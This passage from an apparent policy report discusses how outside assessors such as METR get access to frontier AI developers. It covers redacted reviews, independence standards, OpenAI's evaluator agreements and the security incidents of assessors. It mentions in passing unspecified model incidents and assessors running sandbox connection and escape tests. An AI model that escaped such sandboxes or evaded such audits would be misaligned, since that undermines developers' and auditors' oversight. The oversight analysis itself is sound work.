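| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
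| Models | Ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model | Not specified in the announcement |
| Causes in training | Searches of training data and, ideally, experiments that remove parts of it | Out of scope | Not specified in the announcement |

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Anthropic had already found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR. The eight weeks after the announcement ended in early November, but METR had apparently not published its findings on these incidents by early December.

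METR has since published other work on Anthropic, under changing terms. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also in early discussions with Hugging Face about a role as an evaluator.

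Two reviews in November drew on much more non-public data. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. METR was therefore able to disagree publicly with the company that had given it access.

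The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how redaction can limit what readers can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe important evidence it couldn't discuss in full. A report on sandbox settings would probably need similar redactions. Readers would then have to rely on the assessor's judgment, so the assessor's independence would matter more.

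The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a standard for evaluators' independence. Under it, evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Its signatories also ask developers to admit several organizations and let them report disagreements, which would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly assessor.

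OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. This first phase may lead to deeper access, but until it does, OpenAI decides how much of its pledge to carry out, as it decided the scope in July.

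### When the auditor is the weak point

Every assessor with access is another possible target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of its API key in March. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine when a software flaw silently disabled the login check, and the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work also uses a lot of computing.

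In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. Around the same time, it accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, which mistakenly held some sensitive model output. An independent researcher reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained non-public data, but it considers both incidents near misses. It has since hired a security lead, expanded its logging and separated its public services from its internal systems.

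The key stolen in March worked only for public models. Assessors may also hold keys to unreleased models or to models with their safeguards turned off, and a thief could use one of those to attack other people's systems. A developer can reduce this risk by having assessors work on its premises with its equipment, so that no key leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues count this as an advantage of embedded assessment, though assessors on site also see more secrets than remote testers do.

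Internal auditors pose less risk because they already work within the company's security. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixed arrangement, in which an internal audit chief brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material from them. This would protect a sandbox's settings, but the outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the controls they came to check. They should at least run the connection and escape tests themselves.

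If an assessor uses a laptop that the developer controls, the developer may be able to read or delete the assessor's notes. The two sides can agree to deposit an encrypted copy of the notes with a third party, where neither can change it alone. A leak of that copy would do limited damage if it contained test results and the reasoning behind them but no passwords or model keys.
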